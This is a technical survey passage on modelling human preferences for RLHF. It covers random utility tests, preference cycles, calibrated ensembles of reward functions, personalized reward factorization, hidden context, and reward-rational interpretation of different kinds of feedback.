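The collection also has to reproduce people's choices from menus of three or more options. A set of choice shares fits a random utility model if a single weighted set of rankings produces all of them, so that the share of people who choose A from a menu equals the total weight of the rankings that put A above everything else on it. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) states this definition formally. Machine-learning papers often use "random utility model" more narrowly, to mean a single score for each response plus independent noise.

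If researchers know the shares for every possible menu, they can check for a random utility model with a formula. Let ρ(E, x) be the share of people who choose x from menu E. For each menu D that contains x, the Block-Marschak polynomial is

K(D, x) = Σ (−1)ⁿ ρ(E, x),

where the sum covers every menu E that contains all of D, and n is the number of options in E that are not in D. Suppose there are only three responses. Then K for A on the menu {A, B} is the share who choose A from {A, B} minus the share who choose A from {A, B, C}. The people who make up this difference choose A over B but abandon it when C is available, so they rank the responses CAB. In general, K(D, x) is the weight of the rankings in which x beats the rest of D and everything outside D beats x.

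Since a weight cannot be negative, no K can be negative. According to *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), Block and Marschak proved that this condition is necessary, and Falmagne proved in 1978 that it is also sufficient. Falmagne's proof constructs the weights on the rankings. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (Colonius, 2020) extends the proof to people who name both the best and the worst option.

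With a collection of reward functions, adding an option to a menu can therefore never raise the share of people who choose one of the others. The decoy effect breaks this rule. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard experiment, which Huber and colleagues introduced in 1982. One group chooses between two comparable products, and a second group chooses from the same two plus a decoy that is clearly worse than one of them but not the other. The product that is clearly better than the decoy gets a larger share of choices in the second group. Suppose half of all people choose a thorough answer over a short one, and 60% choose the thorough answer once a clumsier version of it is added. K for the thorough answer is then 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so no collection of reward functions fits. A function that took the whole menu as input could fit, but its score would no longer depend only on the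 prompt and the response.

A collection can handle a milder context effect that a Bradley-Terry model can't. The Bradley-Terry model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the other two. Suppose half of all people like short answers and half like thorough ones. Adding a near-copy of the short answer splits the first group evenly, so the odds of choosing the original short answer over the thorough one fall from 1:1 to 1:2. Two groups of reward functions, one for each preference, predict this correctly. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that people's preferences for text violate the assumption. It describes a case where a large majority of annotators prefer GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's, yet the learned reward function scores GPT-3.5's higher.

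### What preference data for language models show

Liu and colleagues prove that if three or more annotators rank responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The possible rankings need not all be equally likely. But real annotators don't rank at random, since most people put a correct answer above a wrong one. The theorem would also hold if there were only a single cycle among thousands of mediocre responses, which would matter little.

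Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models, show few clear cycles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 of its conversations and found a cycle among three models near the bottom of the ranking. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) selected models from the same dataset and found that GPT-4 beat all the others. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) found that a Bradley-Terry ranking kept the order in 77.29% of triples where one model beat a second and the second beat a third. The other 23% are not all cycles, because some pairs of models were compared too rarely to give a reliable majority. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) reports that data collected inside ordinary apps look more consistent than Chatbot Arena's.

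These four studies compare models across many prompts, and none measures whether people's preferences cycle among responses to a single prompt. A cycle among models doesn't imply that they do, because a model might win on coding questions and lose on poetry.

The size of majorities gives clearer evidence against a single reward. If each response has one score plus independent noise, and majorities prefer A to B and B to C, then the majority for A over C must be at least as large as the larger of the other two. The dueling-feedback study found violations of this condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, in the Arena data. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) tested people's rankings of sushi and found no majority cycles in the subset it examined, but only 69% of triples met its version of the strong condition. A weighted set of rankings can produce violations of the strong condition without majority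 cycles, as the 60–40 example above does.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted such mixtures in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight language models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every combination of model and task, a single score with independent noise could not explain the violations. In most cases, a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, and often better. They also fitted a mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people decide whom a runaway car should hit. One ranking, which gave priority to children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of the comparisons. Another, which gave priority to high-status people such as doctors and executives,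 accounted for 26%, and a third accounted for the remaining 15%.

A good fit doesn't show that the rankings represent different values. When one language model compared city populations, its main ranking put Denver 41st and two lesser ones put it third. That difference reflects confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise affecting several items together could look like a mixture of rankings.

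Language models increasingly replace people as judges, and their preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Some of this comes from the order in which the answers are presented. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a strong correlation between order effects and inconsistent judgments. Order cannot explain all of it, because Chawla and colleagues still found significant violations of transitivity when they held the wording and order fixed.

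There is less evidence on context effects in human annotation. Most annotators see only two responses at a time, so no third response can act as a decoy. A decoy could affect the data when annotators rank a longer list and developers split the ranking into pairs. Even in research on consumer choice, decoy effects are inconsistent. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found decoy effects when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates, but notes that in people the effect can disappear or reverse depending on how the decoy compares with the other options.

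Two papers raise the broader worry that annotators may form preferences on the spot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites experiments from 1971 in which people chose one option over another but rated the rejected option higher. A collection of reward functions fitted to the choices will get the ratings wrong, whatever its size. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) secretly swapped annotators' answers to test whether they would notice. In earlier studies of moral and political attitudes, people noticed only 33% to 50% of such swaps at the time.

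A collection can represent some of this variation well. If an annotator prefers A in 75% of contexts, functions with a total weight of 0.75 can rank A higher. The collection then predicts how often the annotator will choose A, but not in which contexts, unless the prompt records the details that change the annotator's preference.

### Comparing responses without scoring them

Instead of using reward functions, some researchers train a pairwise preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people will prefer. It can represent any cycle, including a single person who always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The simplest versions read both responses together, so they are sensitive to the order of the two and need on the order of K² evaluations to compare K responses with one another, whereas a reward model needs only K.

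Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid the extra cost with their General Preference Model, which gives each response a list of numbers instead of one. In the smallest version, response i gets two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the model computes

s(i, j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ.

The sigmoid function turns s into the probability that people prefer i to j. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If every b equals 1, then s is aᵢ − aⱼ, which gives the Bradley-Terry model.

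The formula produces a cycle if each response's pair of numbers is drawn as an arrow, and three such arrows of length 1 point at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°. Each response is then preferred to the next with s = 0.87, or a probability of 70%. The three probabilities add up to 2.11, which is more than any weighted set of rankings can reach. Making the arrows 2.3 times as long raises each probability to 99%. With 2K numbers per response, the model can reproduce every possible table of pairwise scores among K responses.

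Zhang and colleagues report that their General Preference Model predicted cyclic preferences with nearly perfect accuracy, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. They built that test set themselves, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which models the consistent and circular parts of preferences separately, also uses synthetic cyclic test data. The General Preference Model also beat Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Because RewardBench scores each pair separately, that gain may come from the model's greater flexibility and doesn't show that people's preferences are cyclic.

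A pairwise model doesn't provide a reward to maximise, so training needs another goal. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes the equilibrium of a game between two policies, in which a policy wins when people prefer its response to the other's. For the housemates' cycle, the equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time.

The choice between a pairwise model and a reward collection depends partly on where the inconsistency comes from. If individual people have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, only the pairwise model can fit them. If each person is consistent and the circular preferences appear only when people's choices are combined, both can fit. In that case, the pairwise model merges everyone into one probability per pair, while the collection keeps separate, consistent points of view that developers can inspect or train on.

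### Matching the vote shares

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, ask how many reward functions such a collection needs and how to find them. They assume that each annotator is consistent and could be described by some reward function. For a prompt x and two responses, let p* be the share of annotators who prefer y₁ to y₂, and let p̂ be the total weight of the functions that give y₁ the higher reward. The collection is ε-pairwise calibrated if

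E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε,

where the average covers prompts and pairs of responses drawn from a starting language model. An ε of 0.01 means that the predicted shares are typically off by about 10 percentage points.

A small collection is enough. Drawing k annotators at random and giving each one's reward function a weight of 1/k works like an opinion poll with k respondents. If p* is the share of all annotators who prefer one response in a pair to the other, the expected squared error on that pair is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one possible draw has an error no larger than the average, so k = 1/(4ε), rounded up, is sufficient for a mean squared error of at most ε. That means 25 functions for a typical error of 10 percentage points and 100 for 5 points, regardless of how many people, prompts or responses there are. But the argument only shows that a good collection exists, not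 how to find it, because nobody can observe an annotator's complete reward function.

Exact calibration takes more functions. With m possible responses to one prompt, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. For each pair, some share of people prefers the first response to the second, and these shares are the coordinates of a point. Each ranking of the responses is also a point, with every coordinate 0 or 1, and the shares that a population can produce are the weighted averages of those points. By Carathéodory's theorem, any such average needs at most one more point than there are coordinates, so m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions are enough, or 46 for ten responses.

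Finding a collection of reward functions that reproduces the shares exactly is NP-hard, even with a single prompt and perfect knowledge of every share. Halpern and colleagues prove that a fast method would also solve the classic hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible run backwards. Deciding whether any weighted set of rankings could have produced a given table of shares is just as hard. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can always work, but good approximations may still be possible.

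A calibrated collection might still contain a function that most people would find repugnant. Halpern and colleagues measure how often a function disagrees with a random annotator on a random pair, and call the function an outlier if this rate exceeds β times the lowest achievable rate, plus a margin of (β + 1)√ε. They prove that, for any β of at least 2, outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. Developers can find and remove outliers without new human data by comparing each function with the collection's predictions. The remaining functions have a mean squared error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

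The guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. In the dataset where annotators agreed most, an average of 84% sided with the majority, so even the best function disagrees with a random annotator about 16% of the time. With β = 5, a function would count as an outlier only if it disagreed more than 80% of the time, and outliers could still hold a quarter of the weight.

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build a collection by training one reward model at a time. The first learns to predict the share of votes for each response, whereas ordinary training often keeps only the majority's choice. Each later model learns from the errors that remain. After adding a model, the method adjusts all the weights to reduce the total error. The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best collection.

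They trained eight reward models in this way on each of four datasets, starting from versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of votes | Average votes per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Reward models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.56 | 84% |

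A single reward function has the lowest possible error when it always sides with the majority. On prompts held out from training, two to four functions were enough to beat that error on every dataset, and the gains levelled off at around six functions.

That comparison uses a weak baseline, a single function that always sides with the majority. For a pair that splits 63 to 37, such a function predicts a share of 100%, so its squared error is at least 0.37², or about 0.14. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 63% for that pair, so the experiment's lower limit on error doesn't apply to it. The results therefore show that several rankings match the votes better than one ranking does, but not that they predict vote shares better than a single Bradley-Terry reward function. The case for a collection is stronger once training begins, because a policy that maximises a single reward moves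 towards the top-scoring response even when its lead is narrow.

Small panels also limit what the experiment can measure. If 60% of all people prefer a response and only four vote on it, even a collection that correctly predicts 60% would have an expected squared error of 0.06 against the observed share. The small panel adds the same expected error for every collection, so it doesn't change which one is best.

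Halpern and colleagues also used the functions to rank 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts. The rankings differed noticeably within each collection, though least on the Reddit data. The differences are mild in the printed examples. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the top-ranked responses of five functions were all cautious and varied mainly in tone and emphasis. Some of the functions may therefore reflect preferences about style more than disagreements about values.

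A collection of reward functions that is perfectly calibrated on pairs can still misrepresent how people rank three or more responses. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses ABC and the other half CBA. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If people were instead divided equally among all six possible rankings, every pair would still split evenly, but B would be the favourite of a third of them. A collection that matches one population's pairwise shares also matches the other's, so researchers would have to ask people for the best of the three to tell the populations apart.

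## How many reward functions are needed to cover individual people, and can they be learned?

In the experiments that report a number, six to 32 shared reward functions were usually enough to predict what individual people would choose. But most of those people were simulated, and the researchers had decided in advance how their tastes could differ. Among real raters, the gain over a single reward function ranged from almost nothing to about ten percentage points of accuracy. An algorithm can learn the shared functions if the data show which choices came from the same person, but often can't otherwise.

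The pairwise calibrated collections that Halpern and colleagues describe only had to match the share of people who prefer each response. Covering individuals is harder because each prediction has to be right for a particular person, even one who gave no feedback during training.

### Weighted sums of shared features

Training a separate reward function for each person takes too much data. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that a reward model trained only on one simulated user's answers needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy. Most proposals therefore assume that people judge responses by the same few criteria and differ only in how much each criterion matters to them. The reward that person h gives to response y, for prompt x, is then

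r_h(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y).

The functions φ are reward features, which everyone shares. The weights w belong to the person and may be negative.

Suppose a chatbot has two possible replies to a question about coffee stains, one short and one friendly. Ana and Ben care about brevity, warmth and accuracy, but not equally.

| Feature | Short reply | Friendly reply | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
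|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Warmth | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For Ana, the short reply is worth 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 and the friendly one 1 + 0.4 + 1.5 = 2.9. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this difference of 1.1 gives a 75% chance that she picks the short reply. For Ben, the short reply is worth 1.6 and the friendly one 3.3, so he picks the friendly reply 85% of the time. Ana and Ben give accuracy the same weight, so their preferences differ because of the other two weights.

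Adding Cleo to this model takes three more weights and no new features. Each set of weights gives a different reward function, so three features can produce unlimited reward functions, and the important quantity is the number of features needed. The assumption is informative only if there are far fewer features than people, because a hundred features can describe any hundred people exactly if each feature is one person's reward function.

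A small number of features limits how people's preferences can differ. With two features, ten responses to a prompt can appear in at most 90 of about 3.6 million possible orders. A person's two weights define a direction on a circle, and the order of the responses changes only at directions where two of them tie. Each of the 45 pairs ties at two points on the circle, which gives at most 90 orders. But the features can be as complicated as a neural network allows. If some people want warmth only when the question is personal, one feature can measure warmth in replies to personal questions and another can measure warmth elsewhere.

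### Learning features from many raters

The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues is Gemma 1.1, an open language model with two billion parameters, with its last layer replaced by d outputs, one per feature. The training data are ordinary comparisons, each with an anonymous label for the rater. Training adjusts the features and all the raters' weights together to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model.

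When a new user arrives, the features stay fixed and the algorithm fits only that person's d weights, using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. If Ana picks the short reply, the algorithm receives her choice and the differences between the two replies: 2 for brevity, −2 for warmth and −1 for accuracy. The problem is convex, so an algorithm that keeps improving the fit cannot get stuck at weights that are only locally best.

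Barreto and colleagues also worked out how the number of raters limits what can be learned. Suppose m raters each make n comparisons. For a given model, let the gap be the difference between its average loss on these comparisons and its average loss over the whole population, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ (1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))], where g = ln(2/δ).

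V₁ measures how much the loss varies among one rater's comparisons, and V₂ measures how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. More comparisons per rater shrink V₁/n but don't change V₂, so the bound can't fall to zero if the number of raters is fixed. It does fall to zero as the number of raters grows, even if each makes only one comparison.

For example, let V₁ be 0.05, V₂ be 0.01 and δ be 0.05. If 20 raters make 50 comparisons each, the gap is at most 0.150. Unlimited comparisons from the same 20 raters would lower the bound only to 0.148. Spreading the original 1,000 comparisons over 200 raters, with five each, lowers the bound to 0.034.

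Taken literally, the formula implies that it is best to collect one comparison from each of as many raters as possible, but one comparison isn't enough to work out a person's weights. Barreto and colleagues get around this by treating the fitting of weights as part of the model, which can get extra examples from a person whenever it has to make a prediction for them. In practice those examples come out of the same budget, so the best number of comparisons per rater is more than one.

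The experiments tested the reward-feature model on simulated raters. Each rater either liked or disliked each of 13 hand-written features that a program can compute, such as the response's length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. This allows 8,192 different raters. Between 20 and 100 of them judged the 60,829 training pairs, and another 500 served as new users. The model was not given the 13 features and had to learn its own.

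With 60 raters and 32 learned features, accuracy on new users was 70.5% after ten comparisons from each user, 76.6% after 30 and 79.0% after 90. An ordinary reward model, shared by all users, scored 62.6%. After only five comparisons, the personalised model did worse than the ordinary one, at 58.9%. Accuracy rose with the number of raters, as the theory predicts. With at least 32 learned features, accuracy hardly fell as the raters became more diverse. Thirty-two is more than twice the 13 features underlying the data, perhaps because the learned features only approximate the real ones.

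The rater labels mattered a good deal. Barreto and colleagues also took the ordinary reward model, trained without them, and refitted its last layer to each new user's ten comparisons. Its accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as without the refit. Apparently, the model's features no longer contained the information that distinguishes one rater from another. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which received ten of a user's past choices in the prompt, did no better than chance. That comparison is a little unfair to them, because language models are unlikely to predict unusual preferences such as a dislike of adverbs.

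A more realistic test used existing reward models in place of raters. Each had learned from human preferences, so it represented the average opinion of some group of people. The researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three of the eight or ten models disagreed with the majority. After 50 comparisons from the model it had to imitate, the reward-feature model matched or beat the ordinary model in most cases.

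### How many features were enough?

Several groups developed nearly the same architecture at about the same time. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) takes a frozen reward model that turns each response into 4,096 numbers, and learns features that are weighted sums of those numbers. It requires each person's weights on these features to be non-negative and add up to 1, which can increase the number of features needed. For example, if some people like long answers and others like short ones, it needs one feature for length and another for brevity, whereas a single length feature would be enough if weights could be negative. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses the same method but drops the restriction on weights, so people can put opposite weights on the same feature.

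Bose and colleagues chose the number of features by checking candidates from 2 to 50 on held-out data. They tested the result on two groups of real people. The first was 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. With 150 training comparisons from each worker, accuracy was 66.5%, against 63.7% for a single reward function. The second group came from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. After dropping participants with too few conversations, the researchers trained on 643 people and tested on 643 others as new users. Accuracy for the new users was 71.0%, against 61.0% for a single reward function.

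The PRISM figure is surprising because each new user supplied fewer than four comparisons on average, and Barreto and colleagues found that five were too few. Some of the gain could come from features that help with all users, but at least part of it is personal, because accuracy rose as new users supplied more comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) objects that methods of this kind estimate a single set of weights for each user, however little evidence there is for that user, and don't use similar users' preferences.

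Shenfeld and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons needed by asking each new user about the pair of responses for which the current estimate of the weights is least certain. Fifteen such questions were as informative as more than 40 random ones. They mostly used language models to simulate users. In one dataset, 84 simulated users each had two traits drawn from seven opposed pairs, such as verbose or concise and formal or informal, and the method used eight features. In the other, GPT-4o judged responses on behalf of PRISM participants, using the profiles they had written. On that dataset, using more than six features helped little when each user gave 40 answers.

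They also recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each made 15 comparisons to set their weights, then chose between GPT-4o's default answers and personalised revisions. The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. They were compared only with the default answers, not with answers tailored to other volunteers, so some of the wins may be due to traits that most volunteers liked.

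*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) starts from the ideal point model, an older idea in psychology. Each response is a point in some space, each person has an ideal point, and people prefer whichever response is closer to theirs. This suits qualities that a response can have too much of, such as length. To share information between people, the method places each person's ideal point at a weighted average of K prototypes.

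This looks quite different from a weighted sum of features, but with squared distances it is nearly the same thing. If f is the position of a response and a is a person's ideal point, then

−|f − a|² = −|f|² + 2a·f − |a|².

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels out of any comparison. The rest is a weighted sum of the coordinates of f, with weights that depend on the person, plus one extra feature, −|f|², which has the same weight for everyone.

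Chen and colleagues found large gains on data to which they had added diversity themselves. In one dataset, they applied colour filters to pictures and gave two groups of simulated users opposite tastes in colour. At the strongest setting, their method predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a single reward function. On the summary comparisons, which used real raters, accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

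| Study | Whose choices | Features or prototypes | Where more stopped helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | Simulated raters built from 13 features | 32 in most tests | Accuracy held up under diversity from 32 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 84 simulated users with traits from seven opposed pairs | 8 | – |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | GPT-4o in the role of PRISM participants | 6 | About 6 |
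| Bose and colleagues | Simulated users, 40 real summary raters, 1,286 real PRISM participants | Chosen from 2 to 50 for each dataset | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulated users in two to six interest groups | 1 to 8 | At the number of groups built in |
| Chen and colleagues | Real summary raters | 1, 5 or 10 | 1 |

The rows with simulated raters show that the methods can detect diversity when it exists. They provide little evidence about how many features a model needs to represent real people, because the researchers chose the number of ways in which the simulated raters could differ. In the interest-group experiment, for instance, accuracy approached 100% once the model had as many prototypes as there were groups.

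The real summary data may err in the other direction. Chen and colleagues point out that the raters followed strict instructions on what makes a good summary, and that the project kept only raters who agreed often enough with the researchers. Ratings collected this way mostly show how well people apply someone else's criteria. In a similar dataset of images, people who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time. Participants in PRISM had fewer restrictions, and the gain from using several features was largest on that dataset.

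The overall record is less favourable than these studies suggest. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) calls it mixed and cites 2025 work in which ordinary reward models often matched or beat personalised ones, both at predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting answers.

### What anonymous comparisons leave open

Most preference datasets do not record who made each choice. Suppose people in two towns differ only in how they weight brevity and warmth, and each person makes one anonymous comparison. In Northtown, half of the people give both features a weight of 2, and the other half give both a weight of −2. In Southtown, half give brevity 2 and warmth −2, and the other half do the opposite. The two halves of each town have opposite weights, so every pair of responses splits 50–50 in both towns. A town where everyone chose by tossing a coin would produce the same data.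 No algorithm can tell the three towns apart, however many comparisons it receives.

Labels solve the problem as long as each person makes more than one comparison. Suppose everyone judges two pairs of replies. In the first pair, one reply is one unit briefer than the other, and in the second, one reply is one unit warmer. Each person follows their own taste 88% of the time on each pair. In Northtown, 39.5% of people choose both the briefer and the warmer reply, compared with 10.5% in Southtown and 25% in the town of coin-tossers.

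An anonymous ranking of three replies can also work, since it contains several choices by one person. Suppose the replies are a plain one, a briefer version and a warmer version. If people pick the best reply and then the better of the remaining two, the plain reply comes second in 15% of Northtown's rankings and 77% of Southtown's. This is because most people in Northtown like or dislike both changes, while most in Southtown like one and dislike the other. Chidambaram and colleagues argue more generally that rankings of three responses can identify mixtures of preferences that pairs cannot.

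Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, show how group labels help when half of a population ranks three responses ABC and the other half ranks them CBA, so that every pair is tied overall. If each half assigns rewards of 1, ½ and 0 in its own order, an algorithm with these labels can learn the two reward functions separately and identify B as the only response worth ½ to everybody. A single reward model fitted to the pooled data gives no reason to choose B.

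Even labelled data do not uniquely determine the features. Shenfeld and colleagues note that one can mix the features and adjust everyone's weights to compensate without changing any reward. Ben gives warmth a weight of 0.8 and accuracy 0.5. If we replace these features with their sum and their difference (warmth minus accuracy), and give him weights of 0.65 and 0.15, his reward for every reply stays the same. We can therefore learn people's reward functions from the data without being able to tell whether they think in terms of warmth and accuracy or of some blend of the two.

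This freedom also makes training unstable, because the features and weights are multiplied together and many different pairs of values fit equally well. Shenfeld and colleagues first arrange the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. They then use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find the few patterns that best reconstruct the table, and take these as a first guess at the features and weights. They also penalize large weights to control their scale. Without the first guess, results varied much more between training runs, especially for new users.

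The table needs judgments from many users in the same column, and few public datasets have them. PRISM participants held their own conversations, so they never judged the same responses. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore filled in the table with simulated judgments. However, Bose and colleagues trained on the original PRISM comparisons, so not every method needs users to judge the same responses.

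To find out what their features measured, Shenfeld and colleagues took the main directions in which the responses varied, showed GPT-4 the responses at each extreme, and asked it to label each direction. Some of the labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", matched traits they had used to create the simulated users. Real people don't come with a list of traits to check the labels against. Each label describes a direction in the data, and Freedman cautions that learned features are not inherently interpretable.

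### How hidden differences distort a single reward

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, an ordinary reward model ranks responses by Borda count, which can contradict the majority, as the previous section showed. It can also contradict the average of people's rewards, because it measures how often a response wins and not how strongly people prefer it.

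Suppose a chatbot can answer a question with a joke or a plain answer. For 80% of people, the joke is worth 1 more than the plain answer. For the other 20%, who find it hurtful, it is worth 5 less. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people in the larger group choose the joke 73% of the time and people in the smaller group 0.7% of the time, so the joke is chosen in 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.007 = 59% of all comparisons. A single reward model fitted to these data scores the joke 0.35 higher than the plain answer. But people's actual rewards for the joke average 0.2 lower than for the plain answer (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2).

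The smaller group loses out because each comparison records which answer a rater chose, but not how strongly they preferred it. Somebody who would never accept the joke has about the same effect on the data as somebody who mildly but reliably dislikes it. Rater labels show that one group picks the joke most of the time and the other almost never, but they do little to measure how strongly the second group feels. Raters choose the plain answer 99.3% of the time when the reward gap is 5 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, and telling those rates apart takes hundreds of comparisons. Averaging rewards also assumes that one unit of reward means the same thing for everybody, which comparisons alone cannot establish.

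When labels are unavailable, distributional preference learning can partly help. The model estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. Developers could take a wide range for the joke as a warning that something unrecorded affects how people judge it. They would still not know which users to spare the joke, so the method detects differences between people without adapting to any of them.

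### When differences between users help

The bound of Barreto and colleagues implies that more raters are needed when raters vary more, but Kang shows that this variation also makes shared features learnable. If everyone gave warmth and accuracy equal weight, their choices would depend only on the sum of the two, and it would be impossible to learn how to score warmth alone from any amount of data. Once some people care more about one than the other, the two features can be scored separately.

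Kang's theorem concerns a system that learns while it serves a fixed group of users. At each step, the system uses its current estimate of a user's reward to choose responses, records which one the user prefers, and updates the estimate. Regret is the reward a user loses when the system's top-ranked response is not the best one for that user. Learning is efficient if the users' weights together cover every direction in feature space along which an error could change some user's best response. Under this condition, a simple method that always relies on its current estimate keeps total regret below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Otherwise, no method in a broad class can avoid regret that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

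A simpler condition, sufficient but not necessary, is that the users' weights span the whole space of features. This requires at least as many users with linearly independent weights as there are features, so a thousand people with proportional weights would count as one. Zhong and colleagues study learning from a fixed dataset, and their guarantee of accurate estimates of each party's reward also requires the parties to be sufficiently diverse.

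Kang's guarantee relies on strong assumptions. People's rewards must be weighted sums of features the model can learn, and each user's best response must beat the next best by some minimum margin. In a simulation that met these assumptions, with ten users and ten features, nearly all the regret came early in a run of 400,000 steps. The simulation tests the theory but isn't evidence about people, who may be nearly indifferent between good answers.

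Still, the theorem implies that keeping only the raters who agree with the researchers, as the project behind the summary data did, removes the disagreements from which a model could have learned separate features, even though it makes a single reward function easier to fit. Freedman's proposal is exposed to the same problem as values change, because it learns the features once and afterwards fits only new people's weights. That works as long as the original raters differed on whatever later generations come to care about.

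## What does human feedback contain that a reward function leaves out?

People give feedback that depends on how well the learner was doing before, which a reward function leaves out. They often use praise to point out the right action rather than to reward it, and their comments give reasons and facts that a single number can't express. Adding more reward functions does little to capture any of this. A better model of how people produce their feedback helps more, and with such a model one reward function is often enough.

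### What each kind of feedback tells the learner

Comparisons are the most common kind of feedback in RLHF, but people can guide a learner in other ways.

| Feedback | What the person chooses between | What the learner finds out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips or responses on the screen | Which one is better | Why it is better |
| Rating | The points on a scale | Roughly how good the behaviour is | Differences between behaviours with the same rating |
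| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | One good way to do it | The value of anything off that path |
| Correction | Every nudge the person could have given | A nearby behaviour that is better | Whether a quite different one is better still |
| Stopping the agent | Stopping it or letting it carry on | That something is going wrong | What the agent should have done |
| Comment | Everything the person could have said | Which actions or features are good or bad, and sometimes why | What exactly the words refer to |

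*MAVRL* illustrates some of these differences on a ten-by-ten grid. Simulated demonstrations identified the reward along the demonstrated path but left much of the grid uncertain. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but they could lead to high reward estimates for squares that the agent merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal but little around it, and stops identified the bad squares but not where to go instead.

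### One hidden reward behind every kind

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that a learner can interpret nearly all feedback in the same way. The person has a set of options, even if nobody lists them, and tends to choose the one with the higher reward. Each option stands for some behaviour of the robot. Someone who demonstrates a route chooses it over every other route. Someone who switches the robot off chooses "stay here for the rest of the run" over "carry on", and the instruction "avoid the rug" stands for all the routes that avoid it. The probability that the person chooses option c is

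P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum covers every option c′, and r(c) is the return of the behaviour that c stands for, or the average return if it stands for several. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very high values the person almost never makes a mistake. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

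Suppose the coffee robot starts with even odds on whether Ben minds the rug. The long route returns 7.29, and the short route returns 9 without his rug penalty and 6 with it. Ben picks the long route. With β = 1, he would do this 15% of the time if he didn't mind the rug and 78% of the time if he did, so the robot's probability that he minds rises from 50% to 84%. With β = 3, the same choice raises it to 99%, and with β = 0.2 only to 58%.

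Every piece of feedback has a probability under each candidate reward, so the learner can multiply these probabilities together even when they come from different kinds of feedback. With β = 1, Ben's choice gives odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of the penalty, and a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise them to 26 to 1. If this account is right, the kinds of feedback differ only in their options and in β, so having several kinds is a weak reason for keeping separate reward functions.

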